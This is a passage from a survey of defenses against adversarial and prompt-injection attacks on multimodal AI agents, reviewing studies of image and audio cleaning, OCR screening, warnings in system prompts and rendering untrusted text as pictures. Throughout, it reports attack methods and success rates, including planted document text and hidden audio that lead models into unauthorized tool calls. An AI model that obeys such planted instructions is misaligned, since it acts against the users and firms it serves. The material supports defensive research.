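The second reason is what the attacker knows about the cleaning step, and the adaptive tests show its effect directly. Knowing the model matters at least as much. When Ran and Zhao gave screenshots prepared for one model to the other, the targeted success rate was only 3.4% in one direction and 8.7% in the other, even without cleaning. Similarly, Tae and Lee's sticker broke nearly every task on the model it was prepared for, but only 8.9% or 24.7% of tasks on a related model, depending on which of the two it was prepared for.

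An attacker without access to the agent's model may therefore start with a low success rate, which leaves less for cleaning to remove. This protection is not fully reliable. *Enhancing Targeted Adversarial Attacks on Large Vision-Language Models via Intermediate Projector* (Cao, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports an attack that transfers to commercial models from Google and OpenAI and holds up under defenses. Many firms also run open models, whose weights an attacker can download.

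Results also depend on the model tested. When Yang and colleagues moved their pictures from MiniGPT4-llama2 to the four similar models, the pictures succeeded 52% to 96% of the time. On Qwen2.5-VL, which is newer and has a different design, the same pictures succeeded 8% to 26% of the time. Results on 2023 models may therefore exaggerate the danger to a current agent. They may also exaggerate the benefit of a defense, because a defense that stops an attack on one model may work less well against an attack prepared for another.

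The studies also use different definitions of success. After the same JPEG compression, attacks using the MissClick screenshots succeeded against the same model 4.6% of the time when the attacker needed one particular click, and 19.6% of the time when any wrong click counted. The accounts agent faces both kinds of attack. A thief needs the model to read one specific account number, and cleaning seems to be most effective against such exact goals. Someone who just wants to disrupt the firm's bookkeeping only needs the model to get a digit wrong somewhere.

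### What a low success rate is worth

There is a good case for including compression or a slight blur in the cleaner. Neither requires retraining or an extra run of the model, and the cleaner already has to re-encode the picture to remove hostile file structure. In the MissClick tests, these steps lowered accuracy by 0.6 to 5 points. Even when attackers had prepared for it, JPEG compression reduced their success rate from almost 100% to 28.7% in one study and from 93.3% to 53.3% in another.

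The argument against these tests is that their results can mislead people. A vendor could run a collection of existing attacks through a blur filter, find that fewer than 5% succeed, and advertise the product as 95% effective. A customer who believed this might stop phoning suppliers to confirm new account numbers. The DRIFT result shows how wrong that figure could be, and even 28.7% may be too low, because a better search might find stickers that work more often. For the same reason, Lin and colleagues treat the accuracy measured in their own adaptive test as an upper limit on the model's true robustness.

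Both arguments are sound. A firm can reasonably use the filter as long as it keeps every other control it would have wanted without the filter.

Whether the filter is worth the lost accuracy depends on how rare attacks are. Suppose the firm receives 10,000 invoices a year, and one of them has an adversarial perturbation. If cleaning reduced accuracy as much as it did in the MissClick tests, it would cause roughly 60 to 500 extra mistakes on honest invoices and stop at most one attack. That could still be worthwhile if the bookkeeper catches the ordinary mistakes and the attack would have sent a large payment to a thief. The MissClick tests used screenshots, so the firm would need to measure the loss of accuracy on its own invoices. This would be easy, because it requires only a few hundred old invoices with known totals and account numbers, and no examples of attacks.

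## Laboratory tests of cleaning audio

The voice message about the invoice has probably been through a lossy codec, a compressor that discards part of the sound, before it reaches the accounts agent. *Codec-Robust Attacks on Audio LLMs* (Roh, Monteuuis and colleagues, 2026) lists the usual routes: messaging apps re-encode voice notes with Opus, internet calls use Opus or an older telephone codec, and streaming services convert uploads to AAC or MP3. An attacker who alters a recording must therefore expect compression even if the firm doesn't clean its audio. Early tests suggested that compression also destroyed adversarial perturbations, which would give the firm a defense without a separate cleaning step.

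### What each step discards and keeps

Resampling changes the number of samples per second. A recording with 16,000 samples per second can hold frequencies up to 8,000 hertz, half the sample rate. Converting it to 8,000 samples per second removes everything above 4,000 hertz. Speech stays intelligible, as on an old telephone line, but "f" and "s" become harder to tell apart. Any part of a perturbation below 4,000 hertz also remains. A filter also removes a chosen range of frequencies and leaves the rest.

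Noise reduction usually estimates the background level in each frequency band and turns down anything quieter. This works well on a steady hiss, but a perturbation louder than the estimate gets through.

The MP3, AAC and Opus codecs divide sound into short slices and use most of their data for what people are likely to hear. A loud tone masks quieter sounds close to it in frequency, so the codec can store those coarsely or drop them. The bitrate, in kilobits per second (kbps), limits how much data the codec can use, so it has to drop more at a low bitrate.

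A neural codec, such as EnCodec, learns from recordings how to compress sound. *Attack-Dependent Robustness of Neural Audio Codecs for Adversarial ASR* (Prescott, Lertpetchpun and Narayanan, 2026) describes the steps. An encoder E turns the recording x into vectors, r₁ = E(x). The codec approximates each vector with the closest entry q₁ in a codebook, a learned list of allowed vectors. It then calculates the remainder, r₂ = r₁ − q₁, approximates that with an entry from a second codebook, and so on. A decoder G rebuilds the sound from the sum of the chosen entries.

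Suppose a vector were the single number 3.74, and three codebooks held whole numbers, tenths and hundredths. The codec would choose 4, then −0.3, then 0.04, which add up to 3.74. With only the first two codebooks, it would get 3.7. Using fewer codebooks removes more fine detail, which may include a perturbation, but it also damages the speech.

### Comparing transcripts before and after

Early defenses protected speech-to-text systems. According to *aaeCAPTCHA* (2022), several groups proposed MP3 compression to remove sounds too quiet for people to hear. Another group transcribed part of a recording and compared the result with the transcript of the whole.

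*WaveGuard* (Hussain, Neekhara and colleagues, 2021) used transformations to detect attacks. Suppose the caller asks the firm to ring back, but a perturbation makes the recognizer write a different sentence. WaveGuard transcribes the message, applies a transformation such as downsampling, filtering or rounding the samples, and transcribes it again. With ordinary speech, the two transcripts nearly match. If the transformation disables a perturbation, the second transcript returns to what the caller said, and WaveGuard flags the message as suspicious because the transcripts differ so much.

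WaveGuard reliably detected recordings from four attacks, and it worked with existing recognizers without retraining them. Hussain and colleagues tested it against adaptive attackers with full access to the system. They reported that the defense remained effective when the transformation rebuilt the sound from a representation based on human hearing.

In *Dompteur*, Eisenhofer, Schönherr and colleagues (2021) aimed instead to force attackers to make audible changes. They built an adaptive attacker and confirmed with a hearing test that the changes in its recordings remained clearly perceivable. This helps when somebody is listening, but in the accounts mailbox, the agent may act on a voice message before anyone plays it.

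### EnCodec against an attack that did not expect it

By 2025, researchers were attacking language models that take in sound directly. In *Attacker's Noise Can Manipulate Your Audio-based LLM in the Real World*, Sadasivan, Feizi and colleagues (2025) used full access to Qwen2-Audio, an open model, to make short noises that caused it to output a phrase they chose. Without any cleaning, the noises worked every time across three phrases, two lengths and two volumes.

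The researchers then took a noise aimed at one short phrase and tested three cleaning steps that they had not prepared the noise for. They used the original file and a phone recording of it playing through a laptop speaker.

| Cleaning step | Original file | Played aloud and recorded |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 100% |
| Sample rate changed by 20% | 100% | 0% |
| Sample rate changed by 40% or more | 0% | 0% |
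| Noise reduction at 25% to 75% strength | 100% | 100% |
| Noise reduction at full strength | 70% | 0% |
| EnCodec at 24 kbps | 50% | 0% |
| EnCodec at 1.5 to 12 kbps | 0% | 0% |

EnCodec was the most effective defense. The attack succeeded only at the highest bitrate, where the codec keeps the most detail, and then only half the time. Noise reduction did almost nothing to the original file.

This was a small test of a fixed attack, and Sadasivan and colleagues warned that an attacker who knew about the defenses could adapt to them. They had some evidence for this, because shifting their noises in time made them fail unless the noises had been prepared for shifts.

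### An attack that compression preserves

In May 2026, Roh and colleagues reported an adaptive attack on three open models in three roles: a bank's voice agent, a tool that screens job interviews, and classifiers that check uploaded music. An attempt counted as a success only if the attacker's chosen text appeared word for word in the model's output. The success rate averaged 85.5% after Opus compression at moderate bitrates. The researchers had prepared the attack only for Opus, but its success rate was still as high as 100% on MP3 and 84% on AAC.

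To find the cause of the difference, a comparison test used a conventional attack that was prepared for Opus in the same way and made changes of the same overall size. The table shows the results for Qwen2-Audio on 50 recordings of ordinary banking requests.

| Compression | New attack | Conventional attack |
|---|---|---|
| Opus, 64 kbps | 80% | 24% |
| Opus, 128 kbps | 88% | 26% |
| MP3, 64 kbps | 74% | 22% |
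| MP3, 128 kbps | 88% | 24% |
| AAC, 64 to 192 kbps | 2% | 0% |

The conventional attack never exceeded 26% at any bitrate, so preparation alone does not explain the new attack's success. Where the attacker puts the changes matters more. A codec has to preserve the sound that people would miss. Conventional attacks put some of their changes in sound that the codec drops, but changes in sound that it keeps reach the model along with the speech. Similarly, the patch that survived JPEG compression in the robot tests did so because compression preserves shapes of that size.

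Stronger compression still helped. On Qwen2.5-Omni, another of the three models, the attack on the banking agent succeeded 82% of the time without compression and 36% with Opus compression at 16 kbps. For the copyright check on music, the rate fell from 100% to 29%. A firm could reasonably convert voice messages to a low bitrate if its agent still understood them, but about a third of these attacks would still succeed.

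The AAC row greatly overstates how well AAC protects an agent. With AAC, the attack on the banking agent also succeeded at most 2% of the time on the third model, Audio Flamingo 3, but it still succeeded 54% to 66% of the time on Qwen2.5-Omni. Attacks carried in music survived AAC better than those carried in speech. The attacker in these tests also had not prepared for AAC.

In the comparison on Qwen2-Audio, the changes had about a quarter as much power as the original recording. A listener would probably notice the distortion, although a standard measure of intelligibility stayed high, at about 0.90 out of 1. Recordings that worked on one of the three models did not work on the other two unless the researchers prepared them again.

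The main tests by Roh and colleagues undermine the general argument that lossy compression removes what an attacker needs. They do not directly overturn the earlier EnCodec result, because they used other codecs (Opus, MP3 and AAC).

### Different attacks, different rankings

*When Good Sounds Go Adversarial* (2025) describes WhisperInject, an attack that alters a harmless spoken question so that the model answers with harmful text. Five listeners correctly identified the words in all 66 altered clips they heard, though the researchers acknowledge that the distortion may be noticeable. The researchers had full access to the models. They prepared the recordings without accounting for cleaning, then tested them on 23 harmful goals.

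| Cleaning step | Qwen2.5-Omni-7B | Qwen2.5-Omni-3B | Phi-4-Multimodal |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 78.3% | 87.0% | 69.6% |
| Resampling to 8,000 samples per second | 17.4% | 13.0% | 43.5% |
| MP3, 32 kbps | 30.4% | 21.7% | 43.5% |
| MP3, 128 kbps | 34.8% | 26.1% | 69.6% |
| AAC, 128 kbps | 69.6% | 65.2% | 56.5% |
| Stronger added noise | 26.1% | 34.8% | 65.2% |
| Mild added noise | 52.2% | 30.4% | 73.9% |

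Each goal accounts for 4.3 percentage points, so small differences mean little. For example, mild noise gave the attack on Phi-4-Multimodal only one extra success, so it did not really help the attack. The large differences are more informative. MP3 reduced the attack's success on the two Qwen models much more than AAC did, but in the tests by Roh and colleagues, AAC was the better defense and MP3 did very little. A firm that chose a codec based on one study might have chosen the wrong one for the attack in the other.

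The choice of model mattered just as much. MP3 at 128 kbps prevented more than half of the successful attacks on both Qwen models but made no difference on Phi-4-Multimodal. Resampling reduced the attack's success the most overall, but it never stopped the attack completely, even though the attacker had not accounted for it.

A perturbation's size may also affect whether it survives cleaning. *Never Stop Speaking* (Cheng, Xiang and colleagues, 2026) set a limit on its changes to the audio 2,000 times lower than WhisperInject's. The attack was meant to waste computing power by making a speech model keep generating after it should have stopped. Without cleaning, it reached the output limit 87% of the time on one model and 84% on another, and replies were more than four times their normal length. MP3 compression weakened the attack, but Cheng and colleagues note that an adaptive attacker might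 overcome this, and that compression adds processing time and may reduce speech quality.

### Neural codecs under a stronger test

Prescott and colleagues measured how well three neural codecs protect speech recognition. They attacked the recognizers Whisper and wav2vec 2.0 with small changes to the audio, meant to cause as many transcription errors as possible. The word error rate is the number of wrong, missing and extra words as a percentage of the words spoken. The table gives the rates for a fixed attack on 1,000 recordings of people reading aloud.

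| Recording | Whisper | wav2vec 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| No attack, no cleaning | 5.3% | 3.9% |
| Attack, no cleaning | 38.5% | 10.1% |
| Attack, then MP3 | 19.6% | 17.5% |
| Attack, then Opus | 19.2% | 16.7% |
| Attack, then EnCodec | 10.5% | 5.7% |
| Attack, then DAC | 11.1% | 6.3% |
| Attack, then Mimi | 8.9% | 5.2% |

Random noise with the same size limit barely affected either recognizer, so the errors came from how the attack's changes were designed. All three neural codecs removed most of the attack's effect. MP3 and Opus reduced Whisper's errors but left wav2vec 2.0 with more errors than the attack alone had caused.

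The low bitrates in this comparison favor the neural codecs. MP3 ran at 8 kbps and the others at about 4.5 kbps. MP3 and Opus do much less damage to speech at 16 to 192 kbps, the range Roh and colleagues give for ordinary delivery. The wav2vec result still shows that a cleaning step can cause more transcription errors than the attack it is meant to stop.

The codec damaged the speech when it used very few codebooks and preserved more of the attack when it used many. An intermediate number gave the lowest error rate under the fixed attack, and a designer might easily have chosen that setting.

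This advantage largely disappeared under adaptive attack. Prescott and colleagues first used a standard adaptive method, which can overestimate the robustness of neural codecs because the choice of codebook entries hinders the search for harmful changes. Rounding had misled researchers in the same way before the 2018 retests of image defenses. A second method, which accounted for the codebooks, found much more effective changes. The researchers do not claim it is the strongest possible attack, so the codecs may be even less robust than this test showed.

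### Purifying speech

A neural codec reconstructs sound from a compressed representation. *Defending against Adversarial Audio via Diffusion Model* (2023) introduced AudioPure, which instead adds noise to the audio and uses a diffusion model to remove it, as DiffPure does for images. The model it protects does not need to be retrained.

*Positive-Incentive Noise Predictor for Adversarial Purification in Speaker Verification* (2026) gives the formula for the first stage:

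xₜ = √ᾱₜ · x + √(1 − ᾱₜ) · ε

Here x is the recording, ε is random noise, and ᾱₜ sets the balance between them. If ᾱₜ is 0.99, each sample keeps 99.5% of its value and gains noise with a standard deviation of 0.1, on a scale where the loudest possible sample is 1. A lower ᾱₜ adds more noise, which masks stronger perturbations but leaves the diffusion model more speech to reconstruct. The model might then turn an indistinct "fifteen" into a clear "fifty".

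Researchers have mostly tested audio purification on narrow tasks. According to *Detection-Guided Adaptive Purification with Diffusion Models for Robust Audio Deepfake Detection* (2026), AudioPure handles single-word spoken commands, and a later system, WavePurifier, extends the method to longer speech. The 2026 speaker-verification paper applies AudioPure to systems that check who is talking. These results provide little evidence of how well purification would protect a model that listens to a thirty-second message and then makes tool calls.

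The AudioPure paper criticizes earlier defenses because they remained vulnerable to attackers who knew the whole system. Purifiers should be tested against such attackers too. Adaptive attacks have already broken diffusion purifiers for images, and the neural codec tests show that a weak adaptive attack can make a defense that regenerates speech look much stronger than it is.

*Detection-Guided Adaptive Purification with Diffusion Models for Robust Audio Deepfake Detection* proposes adjusting the strength of purification for each recording, based on a detector's response. Most existing purifiers treat every recording alike. Adjusting the strength could avoid unnecessary damage to ordinary speech, but Lin and colleagues found that a similar approach for images was no more robust than using a fixed amount of noise.

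### Detecting what cleaning misses

In *Hijacking Large Audio-Language Models via Context-Agnostic and Imperceptible Auditory Prompt Injection*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested WaveGuard's approach against a newer attack, AudioHijack. The attacker controls only a recording that the user gives to the model, and does not know what the user will ask. The attacker's changes to the recording resemble the natural echo of a room. On 13 open models, average success rates ranged from 79% to 96% for different kinds of misbehavior, which included unauthorized tool calls on the models that could make them.

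Chen and colleagues applied four of WaveGuard's transformations, but compared the probabilities of the model's possible next tokens instead of two transcripts. They measured detection by AUC, the chance that a detector gives a randomly chosen attack a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen harmless recording. Random guessing scores 0.5, and all four versions scored below 0.6. The researchers suspect that the transformations do not remove the echo-like changes. The result is not a direct retest of WaveGuard, because WaveGuard's original measure does not suit a model that writes open-ended answers.

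They also tried several other defenses:

- Warning the model about injection, with examples, lowered the attack's success by less than 7 percentage points for most kinds of misbehavior.
- Asking the model to check its own answer caught 28% of attacks and wrongly flagged 4% of harmless recordings.
- Hiding parts of the recording and measuring how much the model's output changed gave an AUC of 0.71 to 0.85.
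- Measuring how much the model attended to the recording, compared with the user's request, caught 93% of attacks. Of the recordings it flagged, 98% were attacks.

The last method was by far the best, but it requires access to the model's internal values. An attacker who knew about it reduced the share of attacks caught from 93% to 69%, while lowering the attack's success rate by no more than 10 percentage points. Even without such an attacker, the 98% figure would not hold in an ordinary mailbox, where attacks are rarer than in the test. If half the test recordings were attacks, the detector wrongly flagged about 1.9% of the harmless ones, which would mean about 190 false alarms in 10,000 harmless voice messages.

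### Attackers without the model's weights

In most of these studies, the researchers had the weights of the model they attacked, and most of the models were small, with about 1.5 to 8 billion parameters. The tests are therefore better evidence of what a well-informed attacker can do to a small model than of the risk to a large commercial one.

AudioHijack shows that malicious recordings prepared on open models can sometimes work against commercial services. Chen and colleagues sent such recordings to three voice agents from Microsoft and Mistral. Two of the agents ran models closely matching the open ones, and average success rates on them ranged from 52% to 98%, depending on which misbehavior the attack tried to cause. The third combined the same audio encoder with a larger language model, and rates there ranged from 14% to 65%. Unauthorized tool calls succeeded 58%, 65% and 41% of the time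 on the three agents. The researchers had selected recordings that already worked on their own copies of the open models, so an attacker's first attempt would succeed less often.

Defenders get some extra protection when an attack has to be played through the air. Sadasivan and colleagues' targeted noises failed over the air until they prepared them for playback, and even then a small change of sample rate stopped the recorded version. This protection does not apply when the accounts agent receives a recording as an attachment, because the agent gets the sender's digital file. Roh and colleagues' attacks and WhisperInject were also entirely digital.

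In *Piggybacking on Perception* (July 2026), Liu, Li and colleagues tested attackers who had no access to the model and could only add sound while a user was speaking. The added commands included ones outside the normal range of hearing, ones disguised as noise, and ones in a foreign language. Across ten attack methods and 11 models, the average success rate was 49%. It was highest on Gemini 3 Pro, at 69%, and lowest on Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, at 27%. Without any attack, Flash-Lite carried out only 42% of ordinary commands correctly, compared with 93% for Gemini 3 Pro, so its low figure does not show that it is secure.

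Removing ultrasound from a recording does not necessarily stop an ultrasonic attack. Such attacks exploit imperfections in the microphone that convert the command into sound within the normal speech range before the recording reaches the cleaner. Success also depends on where the attacker's speaker is. At a distance of half a meter, the average success rate fell from 69% with the speaker directly in front of the device to 28% with it at a right angle.

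Liu and colleagues designed a defense that separates overlapping sounds, compares the voices, and blocks the request if a second speaker seems to be giving a command. It reduced the average attack success rate from 71% to 2% for one kind of high-frequency signal, but only from 82% to 34% for an ultrasonic method and from 72% to 29% for foreign speech. The false alarm rate was 1.5% or less in a station, in traffic, on a bus and in a park, but rose to 14% in a cafeteria and 35% in an office meeting, where other people were talking. The researchers expect the defense to be less reliable against a replayed or cloned copy of the user's voice.

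The defense relies on trusting the user's voice, which a voice message from a supplier doesn't contain. If the caller is the attacker and speaks the instruction plainly, there is only one speaker, and a codec designed to preserve speech will preserve the instruction.

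## Experiments with instructions the model can read or hear

A sanitizer has to keep ordinary print and speech, so it also keeps any instruction planted in an invoice or voice message. Researchers have therefore tested defenses that deal with the words themselves. A system can extract and screen the words, tell the model not to follow them, or present them in a form that models are less likely to follow.

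### Seven defenses against a visible sentence

In *Repeat-After-Me*, Chen and colleagues compared seven simple defenses on three commercial models. In each of the 100 test cases, the model received a scanned document, a legitimate question about it, and a tool to use only if the question required it. The attack was a visible sentence on the document, and the researchers refined this sentence by repeatedly querying the undefended model. An attack counted as successful only if the model called the attacker's chosen tool with exactly the right arguments. The table shows the attack success rates.

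| Defense | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.7 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 47% | 47% | 85% |
| JPEG compression at low quality | 21% | 24% | 65% |
| Resolution halved, then restored | 4% | 25% | 57% |
| Model told to treat images as data | 36% | 11% | 14% |
| Model told to use tools only at the user's request | 46% | 8% | 18% |
| OCR text with suspected injections removed | 38% | 19% | 46% |
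| The same, with a warning about the image | 32% | 3% | 16% |
| Full OCR text, marked as untrusted | 21% | 6% | 5% |

No defense brought the rate close to zero on all three models. Each figure is based on only 100 cases, so differences of a few points mean little.

Compression and halved resolution helped only by making the sentence harder to read. They would do the same to an invoice's own small print. The comparison doesn't include accuracy on honest questions, so the 4% for GPT-5.5 may have come with a large loss of accuracy. Gemini 3.1 Pro still carried out more than half of the attacks after either step.

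Chen and colleagues did not adapt any sentence to a defense, so every defended rate in the table is for a fixed attack. An attacker can also start without access to the firm's own model. Without any defense, sentences they refined on Claude Opus 4.7 succeeded in 20% of cases on GPT-5.5 and 39% on Gemini 3.1 Pro.

The researchers placed each document in the user's message, which may have helped the attacker. They expect lower rates when an image arrives as the result of a tool call, because developers train models to give such results less authority, but they did not test this. An accounts agent that fetches attachments with an email tool might therefore do somewhat better than the results in the table.

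### Extracting the words and screening them

According to *Walking the Embedding Space* (2026), the injection filters that companies use work on text and do not examine the pixels of an accompanying image. A system can get around this by turning the media into text:

1. An OCR program extracts the words from the invoice, or a speech recognizer transcribes the voice message. For a photograph, a captioning model can write a description.
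2. A filter looks for instructions aimed at the software instead of the human reader.
3. The system rejects the file, deletes the suspicious passage, or passes the text on with a label.

Extracting the words from an image is usually easy. *If you're waiting for a sign... that might not be it!* (2026) found that most of the vision models it tested could detect more than 80% of the instructions laid over images. Attackers can make a sentence less conspicuous by blending it into the picture, but *Image-based Prompt Injection* (2026) notes that this can make it harder for the model to read and follow.

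Judging whether the text is an injection is harder, because honest invoices also ask for money, and a filter that flagged every payment request would flag all of them. Chen and colleagues had a smaller model, GPT-5-mini, extract the text and leave out anything it judged to be an injection. The attack still succeeded 19% to 46% of the time. One likely reason is that the main model also received the original image, where it could still read the planted sentence.

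Adding a warning to ignore any instruction found only in the image improved the results, especially on Claude Opus 4.7. But the lowest average rate came from a version with no filter, which passed on all the text between two notices that it was untrusted. This may be because a filter that misses an injection presents it as part of a cleaned document, whereas the notices apply to every sentence, though the experiment did not test this explanation.

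A stricter design, which discards the image and gives the model only the extracted text, can backfire because a model may follow commands more often in text than in images. In *What Survives the Shift from Text to Pixels?*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) planted mild commands in 89 documents, such as one to add a marker to the answer. Qwen3-VL-8B, a small open model, carried out the commands 1.1% of the time when it received page images, 41.8% when it received OCR text from the same pages, despite recognition errors, and 71.0% when it received the original text. Correcting the OCR errors in the commands helped the model reproduce the marker exactly but hardly changed how often it tried to.

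Voice messages raise the same problem. *VoiceSHIELD-Small* (2026), which presents a system that transcribes and screens speech, points out that speech recognizers accurately transcribe everything, including harmful commands. Transcription alone is therefore no defense. The voice-separating defense by Liu and colleagues, from the tests of overlapping speech, also checks transcripts and ignores a second voice if its transcript is very short or contains only sounds such as laughter. This check detects meaningful speech rather than harmful speech, which helps explain why the defense raised so many false alarms in an office meeting.

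#### When the task needs no text

Where a task doesn't require reading, a system can remove all the words from an image. In *Physical Prompt Injection against VLM Planners for Robotic Manipulation*, Samarakoon, Muthugala and colleagues (2026) photographed a table with fruit, vegetables and three colored baskets. They asked three models to plan a robot arm's next move while a printed note on the table gave a conflicting instruction. The notes succeeded 27.0% of the time on GPT-4o, 29.4% on Gemini 2.5 Flash and 5.0% on Qwen3-VL-32B. A harmless note never caused the errors the attacks were designed to cause.

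The researchers then used OCR to find any text in the photographs and covered it with a plain color. None of the attacks succeeded in 5,400 further trials, and the models still sorted the fruit correctly. Samarakoon and colleagues acknowledge that covering text could prevent a robot from reading shelf signs or medicine labels. It would also hide everything the bookkeeper needs from an invoice. It could still suit an agent that only checks photographs of delivered goods for damage.

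#### Commands without words

OCR cannot find a command that contains no text. NVIDIA's *Securing Agentic AI* demonstrates attacks that use rows of pictures as a rebus, a puzzle in which pictures stand for words. The models interpreted the pictures and generated code from them, in one case to delete a file. The demonstrations show that the attack is possible but, without success rates, they don't show how reliable it is. A captioning model might list the objects without identifying their combined meaning, or it might solve the puzzle and write out the command as text. NVIDIA concludes that filtering inputs is not enough and that systems should check what a model is about to do, with explicit confirmation for sensitive actions where needed.

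*SnapGuard* (2026) combines OCR with a measurement of the image. It screens screenshots for web agents by looking for text that calls for an action and for unusually smooth changes in brightness. For a screenshot x with a smoothness score φ(x), the designers choose a threshold τ so that

P(φ(x) < τ) ≤ α for harmless screenshots.

If α is 1%, at most about 100 of 10,000 harmless screenshots will fall below the threshold and cause false alarms. The formula doesn't limit how many attacks get through. A planted line in the same typeface as the rest of an invoice might not change the score at all.

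### Telling the model that media is data

The easiest defense to add is a sentence in the system prompt, the operator's standing instructions to the model. It says to treat words inside an image or recording as material to work with, never as orders. Chen and colleagues tried a general version and one about tool use. Both were effective on Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, but the tool-use version lowered the rate on GPT-5.5 by only one point.

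In the robot tests, a similar instruction reduced the success rate from 29.4% to 0.3% on Gemini 2.5 Flash, but only from 27.0% to 6.7% on GPT-4o. Samarakoon and colleagues looked for the cause in the reasons the models gave for their plans. Nearly all the successful attacks (99.9%) came with an explicit mention of the note, so the success rate is roughly the product of two shares:

success rate ≈ share of trials in which the model mentions the note × share of those in which it follows the note.

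| Model | Mentions the note | Follows it when mentioned | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 35.1% | 76.7% | 27% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 52.1% | 56.4% | 29% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 24.2% | 20.7% | 5% |

GPT-4o mentioned the notes less often than Gemini but followed most of those it mentioned. When Gemini resisted a note, it was more likely than GPT-4o to give a reason. The researchers suggest that a warning helps more with a model that already reasons this way.

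The researchers also tested a second check, in which the same model received the photograph, the user's command and the proposed plan in a new call and could correct the plan. This reduced the attack success rate to 4.1% on GPT-4o, 2.9% on Gemini and zero on Qwen. The new call includes the same note, so the model can make the same mistake. These models are now old, and the researchers did not adapt the notes to the defenses.

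All the tests by Liu, Xu and colleagues included an instruction to treat the document as untrusted, but when the document arrived as text, five of the six models still added the attacker's marker 65% to 94% of the time. The sixth, Claude Haiku 4.5's successor, Haiku 5.5, added it 2% of the time. In another experiment, the researchers kept the pages unchanged and had the user either forbid or permit the command in the document. Permission raised the rate on Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite to 100% for both text and page images. The user's wishes affected what the model did, but it still sometimes followed the command when the user had forbidden it.

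The evidence is even weaker for speech. A warning had little effect on most of the hidden attacks in the AudioHijack tests. Liu and colleagues found that two kinds of defensive prompt reduced the success rate of overlapping commands on Qwen3-Omni-Flash, but less than separating the voices did. They attribute the difference to timing, since a prompt can take effect only after the model has received the mixed sound.

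Warnings that work against text may fail when an image is added. Chen and colleagues simulated an OpenClaw agent in a public chat channel, where the standard prompts tell the model not to follow instructions in outside messages. Malicious text messages never succeeded against GPT-5.5 and succeeded 32% of the time against Gemini 3.1 Pro. When the attacker could also send an image, the success rates rose to 90% for GPT-5.5 and 100% for Gemini 3.1 Pro.

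### Showing untrusted text as a picture

Zhang, Baroian and colleagues (2026), in *Render Before Reading*, tested whether models follow an instruction less readily when it comes as an image. They gave six models two conflicting instructions, for example to write about a cat or about a dog, with one typed and the other in an image. Each model followed almost every instruction it received alone, so it could read both forms. When the instructions conflicted, the models followed the typed one between 2 and 300 times as often as the one in the image, depending on the model.

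Their defense, Pictionary, uses this difference. The agent's software intercepts any untrusted text, such as an email or a web search result, and draws it in black letters on a white background without removing or rewriting anything. The model receives the picture instead of the text, while the system prompt and the user's request remain typed.

The researchers tested it against a large pool of attacks, including automated searches tailored to the defense. Seven experts also spent 144 hours looking for attacks by hand. A test case counted as broken if any attack in the pool worked. The table gives the results for banking tasks from AgentDojo, a benchmark in which an agent uses tools that may return hostile content.

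| Model | Untrusted content as text | Untrusted content as a picture |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 97.6% | 9.5% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 83.3% | 31.0% |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 77.8% | 40.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 100.0% | 97.8% |
| GPT-5.5 | 19.0% | 16.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 14.3% | 11.9% |

On DirectInject, a second benchmark in which the user supplies the hostile document, the worst-case rate for GPT-5.4 mini fell from 100% to 17.8%. These results are unusually good for a defense under adaptive attack, but they vary greatly between models. The defense barely helped Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, and the improvement on GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 was about one test case each.

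In a smaller test with three fixed attacks, the researchers compared Pictionary with filters that screen text. Without a defense, the attacks succeeded in 82.1% of cases on GPT-5.4 mini. A filter that locates and deletes injections made no difference, one that rewrites the document lowered the rate to 32.1%, and Pictionary lowered it to 3.6%. These results are also relevant to OCR screening, which would need a similar filter to judge the extracted words.

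#### What it costs

Reading text from pictures lowered success on customer-service tasks by at most 2.1 percentage points. On programming tasks, success fell from 66% to 56% for GPT-5.4 mini and from 66% to 57% for Claude Haiku 4.5, but stayed at 65% for Kimi-K2.6. A single misread character can break a code change or make an account number wrong.

Long text needs to be split across several images, one per page. Putting each long tool result into one tall image cut Claude Haiku 4.5's success rate on honest tasks from 90% to 14%, largely because the service rejected images of that size. Splitting the text into pages raised the success rate to 99%. Images also use more tokens than the text they replace, though the total cost never more than doubled in these tests.

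#### Why models treat pictures differently

Developers train models to follow instructions mainly with typed examples. Zhang and colleagues present evidence that this is why models follow instructions planted in text more often than those planted in images. Before such training, the open model Qwen3.5-9B followed instructions planted in text 2.4% of the time and never followed those planted in images. After training, the rates were 69.0% and 4.8%.

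The researchers then trained three models on harmless instructions in images. Attacks through images succeeded 13 to 19 percentage points more often afterward, although the training data contained no attacks. A developer who trains a model to operate computer screens might unintentionally weaken the defense in the same way.

The approach also worked with sound. When Zhang and colleagues converted hostile text to speech, attacks on GPT-Audio-Mini succeeded only 1.3% of the time, compared with 27.3% for the same content as text. On Qwen3.5-Omni-Plus, the rate was 15.8% for speech and 50.5% for text. They call this a proof of concept and do not recommend it for deployment.

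### Which commands survive the change

Liu, Xu and colleagues examined rendering more closely in a paper published in November 2026. They used 191 documents, each with a question, and planted commands for the model to add a marker, change the format of its answer, or replace the answer with a fixed phrase. The table gives the success rate for text, then for page images.

| Model | Add a marker | Change the format | Replace the answer |
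|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 73.8% → 5.0% | 71.7% → 11.4% | 98.7% → 78.0% |
| GPT-5-nano | 78.0% → 0% | 72.1% → 0% | 29.5% → 1.1% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 2.5% → 0% | 5.1% → 0% | 0.9% → 0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 94.0% → 47.3% | 97.9% → 59.8% | 30.6% → 0.2% |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 65.1% → 4.5% | 61.6% → 1.9% | 0.2% → 0% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 64.9% → 0.6% | 89.3% → 6.7% | 3.6% → 0% |

Rendering lowered every rate, but Qwen3-VL-8B still replaced its answer 77.96% of the time. Testing that model only with added markers would have made rendering seem to protect it well. For the accounts agent, a replaced answer could mean a false total, which is far worse than an extra line.

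The protection also shrank when the attacker could try several commands. In a related test, eight attempts nearly eliminated the difference between text and images on Qwen for all three kinds of command, and on Gemini for markers and formats. On GPT-5-nano, the difference remained clear throughout.

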